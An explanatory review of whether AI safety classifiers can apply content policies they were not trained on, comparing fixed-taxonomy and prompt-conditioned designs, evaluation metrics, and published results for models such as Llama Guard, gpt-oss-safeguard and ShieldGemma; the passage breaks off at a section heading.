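# Can safety classifiers follow policies they were never trained on?

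## Fixed harm categories and policies given in the prompt

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail or guard model, is a model that labels text or images as allowed or not allowed under a policy. The policy is a set of rules with their definitions, exceptions and thresholds. Companies that run chatbots, image generators, forums and comment sections rely on these classifiers because there is too much material for people to check by hand. Policies differ between services and change over time, but a trained model stays the same until someone retrains it. Several developers have therefore built classifiers that take the policy as text alongside the content, so an operator can change the rules by editing a document. Most experiments testing whether this works for policies the classifier wasn't trained on date from 2025 and 2026.

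### What goes in and what comes out

The content may be a user's message to a chatbot, the chatbot's reply, a whole conversation, a forum post or an image. In the simplest case, the output is either "safe" or "unsafe". Many classifiers also give the categories that the content violates and a score between 0 and 1. The operator then decides what to do, such as block the content, send it to a human reviewer or act against the account. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to the company's free moderation service, advises operators to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

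A classifier can check what a user types to a chatbot or what the chatbot replies. These are separate tasks, because a harmless question can get a harmful reply. In an example from *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's classifier of that name, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot advises stealing one from the zoo. A classifier can also screen what people post on a forum or under a news article, where there may be no chatbot.

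Operators also run classifiers in series. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that the company uses small, fast classifiers to find content related to biology or self-harm, then has a slower model judge that content against a detailed policy.

### Three designs

The oldest design has one output score per harm category. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, turns the content x into a list of numbers h(x). For each category c, a final layer (the classification head) takes a weighted sum of those numbers, and a sigmoid function squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

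s_c(x) = σ(w_c · h(x) + b_c)

The operator picks a threshold for each category and flags the content if any score reaches its threshold. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of formal guarantees for guardrails, produces such scores by adding a head followed by a sigmoid to several different transformers. People collect thousands of examples, labelled safe or unsafe under a policy written in advance, and training adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels. OpenAI points out that the classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common.

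A taxonomy is a list of harm categories with a definition of each, and a fixed-taxonomy classifier is one whose input cannot change its categories. OpenAI's Moderation API is a current example. It scores content on thirteen categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and "illicit", which covers advice on how to commit illicit acts. The example requests in its developer guide include content but no policy. In the guide's example of a still from a war film, the API scores violence at 0.86 and graphic violence at 0.38, and flags only violence. Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit built for comment sections, scores text on toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day.

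When a rule changes under this design, someone has to label new examples and retrain the model. The Moderation API had eleven categories when Inan and colleagues compared it with their own model in 2023. The two "illicit" categories were added later, and OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* presents additional harm categories as a feature of a new model. Improving performance on an existing category can also take a lot of data. In OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers*, an earlier model's score on hateful content rises from 0.417 to 0.551 (on AUPRC, a measure explained below) after the addition of 69,000 synthetic examples. Outside customers can't retrain the model and can only move thresholds or ignore categories. An operator with enough labelled content of its own may instead train a dedicated classifier for a single policy, which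 will be fast and cheap to run but will need retraining when the policy changes.

Llama Guard, which Meta built on a seven-billion-parameter language model, moved the taxonomy into the prompt. Each prompt has four parts: an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, a numbered list of categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required output format. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the codes of the violated categories on a new line. The probability it assigns to that first word serves as the score. However, its training data followed a single taxonomy of six categories, which Meta's testers used to label 13,997 prompts and responses.

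Inan and colleagues tried to make the model use the category list in the prompt. In some training examples they deleted categories that the content did not violate. In others they deleted every violated category and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so the model could not memorise them.

The operator can change a rule by editing the prompt, and the software will accept any category, but the model may not apply the new rule correctly. During training, "Criminal Planning" always appeared with the same description and the same kind of labelled content. A model could do very well on such data by learning to recognise six kinds of content and using the prompt only to check which of the six are enabled. It would not need to read the definitions closely, since they never vary. Inan and colleagues also tried other taxonomies, with encouraging results that support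 the case for written policies. This arrangement became very common. *Opir* (2026), a paper on efficient safety classifiers, describes the current generation as mostly language models that classify according to a prompt, and *GSPR* (2025) criticises earlier guardrails for placing one fixed taxonomy in the prompt template for every input.

The third design, used in *GSPR*, addresses this problem by varying the policy during training. Its training data span 19 taxonomies with 167 individual policies. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) went further in *LPG*, designing their 40,000 training records so that no two would have the same list of rules. Their model answers with the numbers of the violated rules, such as "unsafe, policy 3", so an auditor can look up the clause behind each verdict.

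Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, cut the policy down to one yes-or-no question at a time, for instance whether a text promotes violence. Their model compares only the values z that it computes for the answers "yes" and "no":

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

A score above 0.5 counts as a violation. In training, the same harmful text appears with a question about the category it violates, where the right answer is yes, and with a question about a neighbouring category, where the right answer is no. A model that only detects harm in general gets the second question wrong. *SingGuard* (2026) falls between fixed categories and policies given in the prompt, with a default taxonomy that operators can replace with their own active rules.

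Policy-conditioned classifiers take the policy as input and are meant to judge by that text. Llama Guard fits this description by its interface, but hardly by its training. A model trained on many policies also lets an operator change a rule by editing the text, without retraining, but the operator still needs to check that the verdicts change accordingly. Another option is to give the policy to a generic model, meaning an ordinary instruction-tuned language model with no special training for the task. Many experiments include a generic model for comparison, because if a specialised classifier follows policies less well, its training has weakened that ability.

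### One message under two policies

Take an invented message: "If you only have the hash of a password, run it through a cracking tool with a list of common passwords. Short ones fall in minutes." (A hash is the scrambled form in which a website stores a password.)

A cybersecurity training platform's policy allows explanations of attack techniques, including working steps, but blocks any message that names a real person, account or system as the target. A children's service's policy blocks any message that explains how to get into an account or device without permission, even in general terms or as a joke. The training platform should allow the message because it names no target, but the children's service should block it because it explains how to get into an account. Calvi and colleagues make the same point with a cybersecurity research tool and a platform for mental health support.

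A fixed-taxonomy classifier computes a function of the message alone, f(x), so it returns the same answer when both platforms send the same message. Answering "allowed" lets through a message that the children's service forbids, while answering "blocked" blocks a lesson on the training platform. More training data cannot help, because the input lacks the information that separates the two cases. A policy-conditioned classifier computes f(x, P), where P is the policy, so it can return a different answer for each platform, though it is not guaranteed to.

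Operators can partly solve this by setting their own thresholds, since they receive scores as well as flags. Suppose the message scores 0.6 for "illicit". If the training platform flags at 0.8 and the children's service at 0.3, both get the right verdict. But suppose a second message, "Mrs Hall next door never changed the password on her router, so just log in as admin", scores 0.5 because its wording is mild. The training platform must block this one because it names a target, but no threshold blocks a message at 0.5 and allows one at 0.6. Changing the threshold makes a classifier stricter or more lenient on the criterion it learned, but the training platform needs a different criterion.

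The same content under two policies that require opposite verdicts forms a policy-flip pair, and researchers now build whole tests out of such pairs.

### Degrees of unfamiliarity

An unseen policy is one whose categories or definitions were absent from the classifier's training. It can be anything from a new label on an old category to a rule that contradicts everything in the training data. The scale below runs from policies nearest the training data to those furthest from it. This order is provisional, meant for comparing experiments, and doesn't come from the studies, so the steps may differ in difficulty and the sequence may be wrong for some models.

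- Renamed or removed categories. In the work of Calvi and colleagues, the training taxonomy has "Indiscriminate Weapons" and the test taxonomy has "WMDs". Removal means that the operator strikes a category from the list, and content that violated only that category becomes allowed.
- A moved boundary within a known category. One policy may permit nudity in medical or educational images while a family policy blocks it everywhere, an example from Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) judges the same images under five policies that run from permissive to strict.
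- A new kind of harm. OpenAI suggests a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating in the game, and a review site that wants to find fake reviews. None of the thirteen Moderation API categories fits either.
- Rules of a specialised domain. Li and colleagues mention a recruitment chatbot that must not discriminate and a financial adviser that must give the disclaimers regulators require. *Poly-Guard* (2025) draws its safety policies from eight domains. A violation here may consist of something missing, such as the disclaimer, and a model trained to spot harmful words has nothing to spot.
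- Rules that contradict what the model learned to treat as harmful. The training platform's permission to explain password cracking is one. In the other cases prior learning is some help or at worst beside the point, but here it pulls towards the wrong verdict.

Removing a category is an imperfect fit for the top of this list because, like outright contradiction, it requires the model to pass content that it learned to flag. It is grouped with the mild cases because it introduces no new concept and because some classifiers, including Llama Guard, were trained to handle it.

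A policy can also be new in its structure, whatever its topic. A rule may have exceptions, one rule may take precedence over another, or the policy may require a severity grade instead of a yes or no. (Microsoft's Azure content service, for example, grades content from 0 to 6.) *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around policy structure. Its first level has about 16 rules per policy, which can be checked one by one. The second level adds exceptions and conditional rules and raises the average to nearly 29.

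In one case, a chatbot advises a user on a named person's social-media content without adding that this is not legal advice, which breaks a rule. But because the user is under pressure from a deadline and an editor, an exception replaces that rule with a duty to tell the user to stop compiling data until lawyers have cleared it. The chatbot does not do this either, so the correct answer is that it violated the exception, not the original rule.

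A third level keeps these kinds of rules but rewrites them with entirely fictional concepts, so knowing real safety policies helps little. Comparing it with the second level gives some idea of how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliar concepts and how much from structure.

Studies that report results on unseen policies may differ widely in how far those policies are from the training policies. The twelve held-out policies of Song and colleagues all lie within seven risk categories that also appear in training, so they only move the boundaries of familiar categories. Calvi and colleagues designed their test taxonomy separately from the training one, but ten of its twelve top-level classes have a loose counterpart there. A good result on either test is little evidence that a classifier can follow a policy on an unrelated subject, such as cheating in games.

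### Precision, recall, F1 and AUPRC

Suppose ten messages come in, and four of them violate the policy. The classifier gives the violations scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.30. The six harmless messages get 0.80, 0.55, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are true violations. Recall is the share of true violations that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are. All three depend on the threshold:

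| Threshold | Flagged | True violations among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 4 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The last two rows have nearly the same F1, but an operator would notice the difference at once because one setting misses a violation and the other flags three harmless messages. Precision and recall were further apart in a real case, when Calvi and colleagues trained their model on public datasets alone and tested it on categories from their separate taxonomy. Precision was 90.8% and recall was 46.0%, so nearly everything the model flagged was a violation, but it missed more than half of the violations. Its F1 was 61.1%.

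AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, does not depend on a single threshold. A common way to compute it is to go down the ranking from the highest score and average the precision at each true violation. Here the precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7, which average 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of violations in the test set, about 0.4 here. AUPRC figures from test sets with different shares of violations are therefore not directly comparable.

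AUPRC can only be computed from scores, and some classifiers output only a label. Inan and colleagues could not compute it for GPT-4, so they used precision, recall and F1 instead. AUPRC has a bigger problem with unseen policies. A high value means that some good threshold exists, but operators usually find that threshold by trying several on labelled examples, and an operator who has just written a new policy has no labelled examples.

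### Three views

The first view is that a written policy is enough, because a capable model can apply clear rules it has never seen. OpenAI says reasoning helps its models do this. The second view is that specialised classifiers stay tied to the policy they were trained on, whatever the prompt contains. Li and colleagues found evidence for this when they deleted the violated rule and one such classifier usually kept its verdict. The third view is that a new policy needs labelled examples. OpenAI lends this some support too, conceding that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform its policy-reading model.

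## The view that a written policy is enough

OpenAI is the best-known defender of the view that a written policy is enough. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models of roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters that anyone can download. Both are general-purpose gpt-oss models with extra training for classification. They take a policy and a piece of content, reason about them in writing and give a verdict. The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that supplies open-source moderation software, helped with the release and takes the same view.

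### Why operators want it

One reason for this view is that OpenAI can change a Safety Reasoner policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. When it launches a new model, it often starts with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns about the risks.

Many risks also have few examples to train on. A gaming forum that has seen only six posts advertising a new cheating tool can't train a classifier on them, but a moderator who has read them can write a paragraph on what they have in common and how an innocent question about the tool would differ. OpenAI says its approach does especially well when samples are scarce or harms are still changing.

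A written policy also helps moderators correct mistakes. A classifier trained on labels keeps its rule in its weights, where nobody can read it. When a policy-conditioned classifier gives a bad verdict, a moderator can look for the clause responsible, rewrite it and run the same post again. ROOST and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* suggests testing a draft policy on content before adopting it, to find definitions that are too broad, and asking the model to cite the rules behind each verdict. The model's written reasoning is less dependable than the policy, however. According to *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), OpenAI's technical report on the two models, this reasoning can contain invented material, including wording that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt.

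These are good reasons to want a classifier that follows new policies, but they don't show that anyone has built one. ROOST's chief technology officer, Vinay Rao, called gpt-oss-safeguard "skillful at understanding different policies" after ROOST tested it. However, Rao gave no figures and spoke as a partner in the release, so the argument that a written policy is enough depends on the experiments.

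### Llama Guard on OpenAI's taxonomy

In an early experiment in 2023, Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on a taxonomy other than Meta's. They used 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own moderation categories, and measured how well the model separated unsafe prompts from safe ones overall. Llama Guard reached an AUPRC of 0.837 with Meta's taxonomy in the prompt, and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions instead. Adding two to four examples per category raised the score to 0.872, above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own moderation API, whose training data resembled the test set.

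Inan and colleagues concluded that adapting to a new policy through the prompt alone is effective. But a model from another company, with no training on OpenAI's labels, came close to OpenAI's classifier before it received any of OpenAI's policy. Adding the policy text raised its score by only 0.010, and adding examples raised it by another 0.025.

The most likely explanation is that the two taxonomies overlap. Both cover hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, so a prompt that is unsafe under one is usually unsafe under the other. They differ mainly in how they divide the material. Meta's taxonomy doesn't separate hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence, and it gives no specific guidance on harassment, graphic violence or sexual content involving minors. These differences matter little when the only question is whether a prompt is unsafe. The results were lower when Inan and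 colleagues scored each of OpenAI's categories separately, so that a wrong category counted as an error. Because the two policies agree on most prompts, the small gain doesn't show whether Llama Guard followed the new text or ignored it.

The same paper's second transfer test used ToxicChat, a set of real user messages to a chatbot that none of the classifiers had trained on. Llama Guard scored 0.626, against 0.588 for OpenAI's API and 0.532 for Perspective API. Llama 2, the generic model that Llama Guard was built on, couldn't produce answers in the required format. Inan and colleagues then trained both models on ToxicChat's labels, and Llama Guard needed only a fifth of the data to match Llama 2's result with all of it. Learning one taxonomy had evidently made another easier to learn, but Llama Guard learned the second from labelled examples, not from the policy text alone.

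### OpenAI's results for gpt-oss-safeguard

Generic models had become much better by 2025, and OpenAI could compare gpt-oss-safeguard with the gpt-oss models it was built on. In OpenAI's internal test, a model receives one text and several policies at once. It gets the text right only if its labels match the reference labels under every policy. OpenAI also reports F1 on ToxicChat and on the moderation set it released in 2022, which Inan and colleagues used.

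| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI Mod F1 | ToxicChat F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The all-or-nothing rule makes the 46.3% accuracy much lower than the model's accuracy on each policy. If a model is right on each policy with probability p, and its errors on different policies are independent, it gets all n labels right with probability pⁿ. With five policies, 46.3% corresponds to about 86% per policy, and the larger base model's 32.5% corresponds to about 80%. The same 46.3% would correspond to about 68% per policy if there were two policies, and about 93% if there were ten.

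This calculation generously assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster on a few difficult texts, the accuracy per policy is lower than the calculation gives. Accuracy also tends to look high when most texts break few of the policies, because a model can then be right most of the time by answering "no violation".

OpenAI's technical report doesn't give the number of policies per text or indicate whether the test policies were absent from training. Neither do the launch announcement, the user guide or the company's 2026 post on policies for teenagers. The second omission matters more here, because the extra training raised accuracy by 13.8 points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller, and the reason is unclear. The models may have become better at reading policies in general, or they may have become familiar with OpenAI's policies, or at least with how OpenAI writes them and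 what its experts count as a violation. OpenAI calls it "especially surprising" that such small models beat gpt-5-thinking, but it would be much less surprising if they had trained on the test policies.

The results on the two public datasets don't settle this. OpenAI supplied its internal safety policies for the 2022 set, with one adapted to later changes, and a short handwritten prompt based on some of those policies for ToxicChat. Neither is a hard test of following an unfamiliar policy, because the subjects are familiar and the policies come from OpenAI. The specially trained models' advantage over the base models also shrinks to between 2.5 and 4.2 points. This is fairly good evidence for written policies in general, since a generic model does nearly as well once it has the policy, but weaker evidence for what the special training adds.

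Developers of other policy-conditioned classifiers also report transfer. Li and colleagues tested their LPG model on three benchmarks that it had not seen in training. Two of them cover general safety and come without policies, so the researchers generated rules from each benchmark's categories. The third, PolicyGuardBench, is further from ordinary moderation. It consists of records of software agents operating websites, labeled by whether they broke a stated policy. LPG reached an F1 of 77.85 there, slightly above the 77.02 of DynaGuard-4B, which also takes its rules from the prompt. GPT-4o, a much larger generic model, scored higher than both.

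### What the author of a policy has to write

How well a model follows a new policy depends partly on how the policy is written. ROOST and OpenAI recommend four parts for a policy prompt: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what violates the policy and what doesn't, and examples. The prompt should include four to six short borderline examples, some that violate the policy and some that don't. It should avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and provide a route to human review for ambiguous cases. The required output format should appear near the top and again near the bottom.

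The model can give reasonable output with policies of around 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but early testing suggested that 400 to 600 tokens work best. Policy writers with a long policy covering several categories should compress each category to 300 to 600 tokens, including an example or two of each verdict. Several policies can share a prompt, with "small but meaningful" losses in accuracy. Many real policies are far longer than this. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) puts Meta's content policy at 26,298 words, so someone has to decide which of its qualifications to leave out.

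The guide also prints a sample policy on dangerous activities for a service used by teenagers. It contains more than twenty labelled examples and runs well past 600 tokens. Some of the examples clarify cases that a definition would leave vague. "Where can I buy Benadryl?" is allowed, but the same question with "to try the challenge" at the end is a violation. Ear-piercing instructions are also labelled a violation, even though they open with a safety warning. An operator who writes a policy like this one has supplied a small set of labelled data, so the classifier isn't adapting from rules alone, even though the set is far smaller than the thousands of examples used to train a dedicated classifier.

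Writing precise rules is hard even for specialists. The guide's sample spam policy has severity levels 0, 2, 3 and 4, and the model is supposed to lower the severity by one when a case is unclear. An unclear case at level 2 would move to level 1, which the policy doesn't define. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) that experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into operational rules, because the task requires knowledge of both the subject and AI. This can lead to gaps in protection, inconsistent enforcement or filters that block too much. To help, OpenAI published six ready-made policies for services with teenage users, with advice from outside organisations including Common Sense Media, and encouraged developers to adapt them.

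Once the policy is written, the operator still has to check whether the model applies it correctly. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) announces a 1.7-billion-parameter model that reads the operator's policy and scores several categories in one pass. Its advice on choosing between such models starts with each model's accuracy on the operator's own policy. Measuring this accuracy requires content with known correct verdicts, so even a policy-conditioned classifier needs some labels, if only to test it.

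### Drafting the policy automatically

If writing the policy is the bottleneck, a language model might do that too. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, built a system called Deep Policy Research that starts from a short definition of a domain and searches the web for the rest. In each round, a language model reads the current draft and writes search queries about missing definitions, edge cases and high-risk subtypes. It turns the results into short rules, each with a condition and a verdict, then merges duplicates, drops vague rules and resolves conflicts in favour of better-supported sources. It then groups the rules by their key phrases into titled sections, which also help guide the next round of searches.

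Wu and colleagues tested the drafts by changing only the policy given to a fixed model. On five categories of OpenAI's moderation set, replacing the short definition with the full draft raised average F1 from 0.752 to 0.792 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.810 to 0.831 for Qwen2.5 7B. These are moderate gains on familiar harms, much like Llama Guard's. With both models, six randomly chosen labelled examples did worse than the short definition.

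Their second test is more informative. Taboola, an advertising company whose staff took part in the study, has a policy for advertisements written by its own experts. Wu and colleagues removed the section on one domain, or replaced it with another text, and left the rest of the policy in place. The figures are F1 scores from single runs of the model:

| Text supplied for the domain | Misrepresentative | Finance claims | Exploitative | Offensive |
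|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.714 | 0.500 | 0.793 | 0.714 |
| One-sentence definition | 0.701 | 0.553 | 0.839 | 0.679 |
| Automatic draft | 0.727 | 0.597 | 0.908 | 0.786 |
| Experts' section | 0.740 | 0.833 | 0.920 | 0.893 |

The finance column is some of the best evidence for the view that a written policy is enough. The same model went from 0.500 to 0.833 when it was given the experts' text, with no retraining. It must have used the text, because it could not have guessed those rules. For misrepresentative advertisements, the experts' text added only 0.026, presumably because the model's default standard for misleading advertisements, together with the rest of the policy, already matched most of Taboola's. A written policy helps most where it differs from common conventions. Automatic drafting fails in the same places. The finance rules depend on the company's own compliance language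 and on fine distinctions between disclaimers, which aren't on the open web, so someone who knows the rules has to write them down.

### Independent tests in 2026

Majumdar and colleagues made the closest independent comparison of rules with examples. They collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and labelled them by hand under its policy. They gave the policy to general-purpose models that can read both text and images, in versions ranging from bare label definitions to the full text with principles, detailed rules and exceptions. The detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. On randomly chosen posts, Gemini 3.5 with the full policy reached an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system.

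In another arm of the experiment, the models received past moderation decisions instead of the policy, ten for each label plus ten safe posts. Gemini 3.5 scored 0.59 with these examples, at 2.7 times the cost. Gemma 4, which anyone can download, scored higher with the written policy (0.52) than with the examples (0.47). So the policy text helped at least as much as about a hundred examples, and it was cheaper to process.

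However, only 2.7% of the random posts, or about 27, were violations, so the difference between 0.60 and 0.59 is meaningless and even the larger differences are uncertain. The researchers labelled the posts themselves, without professional moderators. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' detailed rules, so the ones in the prompt came from Hive, the company whose software automates some of Bluesky's labels. The labels, such as nudity, threats and self-harm, are also familiar. Between 95% and 96% of a model's decisions stayed the same whichever version of the policy it received, which suggests that the models had already learned most of what to flag and that the policy text made only small corrections. The good results also came from generic models. Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral did worse than their generic counterparts under the same policy.

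gpt-oss-safeguard scores well in tests on standard harms. In *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of supervision systems, the 20-billion-parameter version detected 97.4% of harmful outputs about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while gpt-oss-20b detected 66.5%. But Qwen3Guard, a fixed-taxonomy classifier, detected all of them in its strict setting, so an operator can learn little from results in this category about how well a model follows new policies. Detection rates also don't account for false alarms.

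Zhang and colleagues ran the hardest outside test of gpt-oss-safeguard, on their SafePyramid benchmark. A model must name the rules that a conversation violates, typically five to seven, and one missing or extra rule makes the answer wrong. They tested it both with the whole policy in one prompt and with one rule at a time, alongside the parts of the policy relevant to that rule. The table gives the percentage of conversations with a fully correct answer.

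| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Fictional concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |

The 38.6% for separate rules is better than it looks, because with about 16 rules per policy it corresponds to about 94% accuracy per rule, again assuming independent errors. Some of the failures may also be errors in the benchmark. Language models wrote the policies and decided the labels. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels in a sample, but with this kind of scoring every wrong label counts against the model.

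Label errors can't explain the fall to 2.0%, though, because the same model scores 42.3% on the same conversations and rules when it judges one rule at a time. It can apply most of the rules, including their exceptions, but it can't handle nearly thirty of them in one prompt. GPT-5.5's score falls much less, so this is partly a limit of smaller models. The prompts were also longer than ROOST and OpenAI advise, averaging 2,800 tokens including the conversation. An operator could avoid the problem by splitting a long policy into separate rules, but this would require many more calls to the model. Somebody would also first have to work out which exceptions and conditions belong with each rule, as Zhang and colleagues did for the models they tested.

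## The view that specialised classifiers stay tied to their training policy

Splitting a long policy into single rules helps only if the classifier applies each rule as written. Sceptics doubt that it will, because a classifier trained under one unchanging policy, as Llama Guard was, can do well without relying much on the definitions. They think safety fine-tuning (further training of a language model on content labelled safe or unsafe) leaves a fixed concept of harm in the weights that a new prompt does little to change.

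If that is right, a generic model should cope better with an unfamiliar policy than the classifier that a developer built from it.

### A policy for financial firms

A financial firm may not want its chatbot to answer "Should I buy SPY today?", even though the question is harmless by most standards (SPY is a fund that tracks the American stock market). *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy for such firms. It puts this question under "Financial Services Impartiality", which covers advice on whether to buy, sell or hold. Other categories include market abuse and the disclosure of confidential information. At four events, people with backgrounds in finance, security and AI engineering tried to make financial question-answering systems break these rules. Annotators then labelled the 10,400 messages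 the participants had sent.

Gehrmann and colleagues ran several classifiers on these messages twice, once with each developer's own categories in the prompt and once with the financial categories added. The added categories barely helped Llama Guard 3, which caught 22% of the violations without them and 23% with them, while its F1 stayed at 0.36. The original Llama Guard got worse, with recall falling from 7% to 2%.

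By contrast, ShieldGemma, Google's classifier, increased its recall from 10% to 35%, and from 0% to 73% on impartiality. But it also went from flagging none of 649 ordinary business queries that broke no rule to flagging 32.8% of them. The new text clearly affected its verdicts, though not as precisely as the definitions required.

Gehrmann and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning had tied the classifiers to their own taxonomies. Their experiment included no generic models, so it couldn't rule out the simpler explanation that financial rules are hard for any model of this size.

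### Five classifiers and their generic partners

Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, supplied the missing comparison. The work comes from Bloomberg, Virginia Tech and Johns Hopkins, and four of its six authors also worked on the 2025 study, so the two are not independent. It pairs five classifiers with generic models of the same families and tests them on four datasets:

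- Aegis 2.0, NVIDIA's collection of prompts to chatbots, with 12 categories such as violence, threats and profanity.
- AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, with 1,204 prompts in 14 categories.
- Do-Not-Answer, 939 requests that a chatbot should refuse, some in familiar categories and some in newer ones, such as treating the chatbot as a human.
- FinancialRisk, an updated version of the 2025 data, with 2,333 test messages in eight categories.

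Liu and colleagues classify the first two policies as seen, Do-Not-Answer as mixed and FinancialRisk as unseen. They put each dataset's taxonomy in the prompt. The models had to decide whether a message was unsafe and, as a separate task, name the categories it violated. Each cell below gives the classifier's score, then its generic partner's.

| Classifier / generic partner | Aegis, F1 | FinancialRisk, F1 | FinancialRisk, recall | FinancialRisk, category F1 |
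|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B / Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.58 / 0.98 | 0.22 / 0.19 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B / Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.77 / 0.83 | 0.65 / 0.81 | 0.55 / 0.83 | 0.53 / 0.50 |
| ShieldGemma-2B / Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.65 / 0.81 | 0.48 / 0.72 | 0.44 / 0.19 |
| ShieldGemma-9B / Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.59 |
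| Granite-Guardian-8B / Granite-8B-Instruct | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.83 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.80 | 0.25 / 0.43 |

Liu and colleagues first cite the drop in F1 from Aegis to FinancialRisk, which is 12 points for Llama-Guard-3-8B and 14 for ShieldGemma-9B. That comparison is weak because the datasets differ in more than their policies. Violations make up roughly 57% of the Aegis messages and 38% of the FinancialRisk ones, judging by the precision of the smallest Llama, which flags nearly everything. F1 falls when violations are rarer, even if a classifier catches the same share of them and raises false alarms at the same rate. By this estimate, that effect alone would lower F1 by two or three points for Llama-Guard-3-8B and about five for ShieldGemma-9B.

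The generic partner is a better control because it faces the same messages. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost only two points from Aegis to FinancialRisk, and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct lost four. Llama-Guard-3-8B was already six points behind its partner on Aegis, so its 16-point deficit on FinancialRisk can't all come from the unfamiliar policy. The ten points by which the gap widened are a fairer estimate of the policy's effect. The gap also widened by ten points for ShieldGemma-9B, 18 for ShieldGemma-2B and five for Granite Guardian. It did not widen for Llama-Guard-3-1B, which scored higher than its partner on FinancialRisk.

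The smallest pair is weak evidence either way. Flagging every FinancialRisk message would give an F1 of about 0.55, so the generic model, which scored 0.54, can't do the task, and Llama Guard's 0.58 is barely better. Granite Guardian's three-point deficit is also small for a test set with roughly 900 violations. The evidence for the view comes from the other three pairs, where the generic model leads by 10 to 16 points.

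Some of that lead may come from the choice of threshold. Liu and colleagues scored ShieldGemma-2B on its yes-or-no answers, which had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.48. A lower threshold might have caught many more violations with few false positives. Evaluation choices like this can greatly change a score. Google's own report, *ShieldGemma* (2024), gives ShieldGemma-9B an F1 of 0.821 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, using the relevant definitions and the best threshold. In *Granite Guardian* (2024), Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues gave the same model only the "Dangerous Content" definition, used its answers without tuning a threshold, and got 0.234.

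The choice of threshold can't explain the result for Llama-Guard-3-8B, however. On FinancialRisk, its precision is almost the same as that of the generic model it is paired with (0.80 against 0.79), but it catches only 55% of violations, compared with 83% for the generic model. Lowering its threshold would catch more violations but would probably push its precision below the generic model's.

The models being compared also used different prompts. The classifiers used their developers' templates with the new definitions filled in, and ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian judged one category at a time. The generic models used a prompt from NVIDIA that lists every category at once. Part of the lead could therefore come from the prompts, which would be easy to check by rerunning the comparison with matched prompts.

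### Naming the violated category

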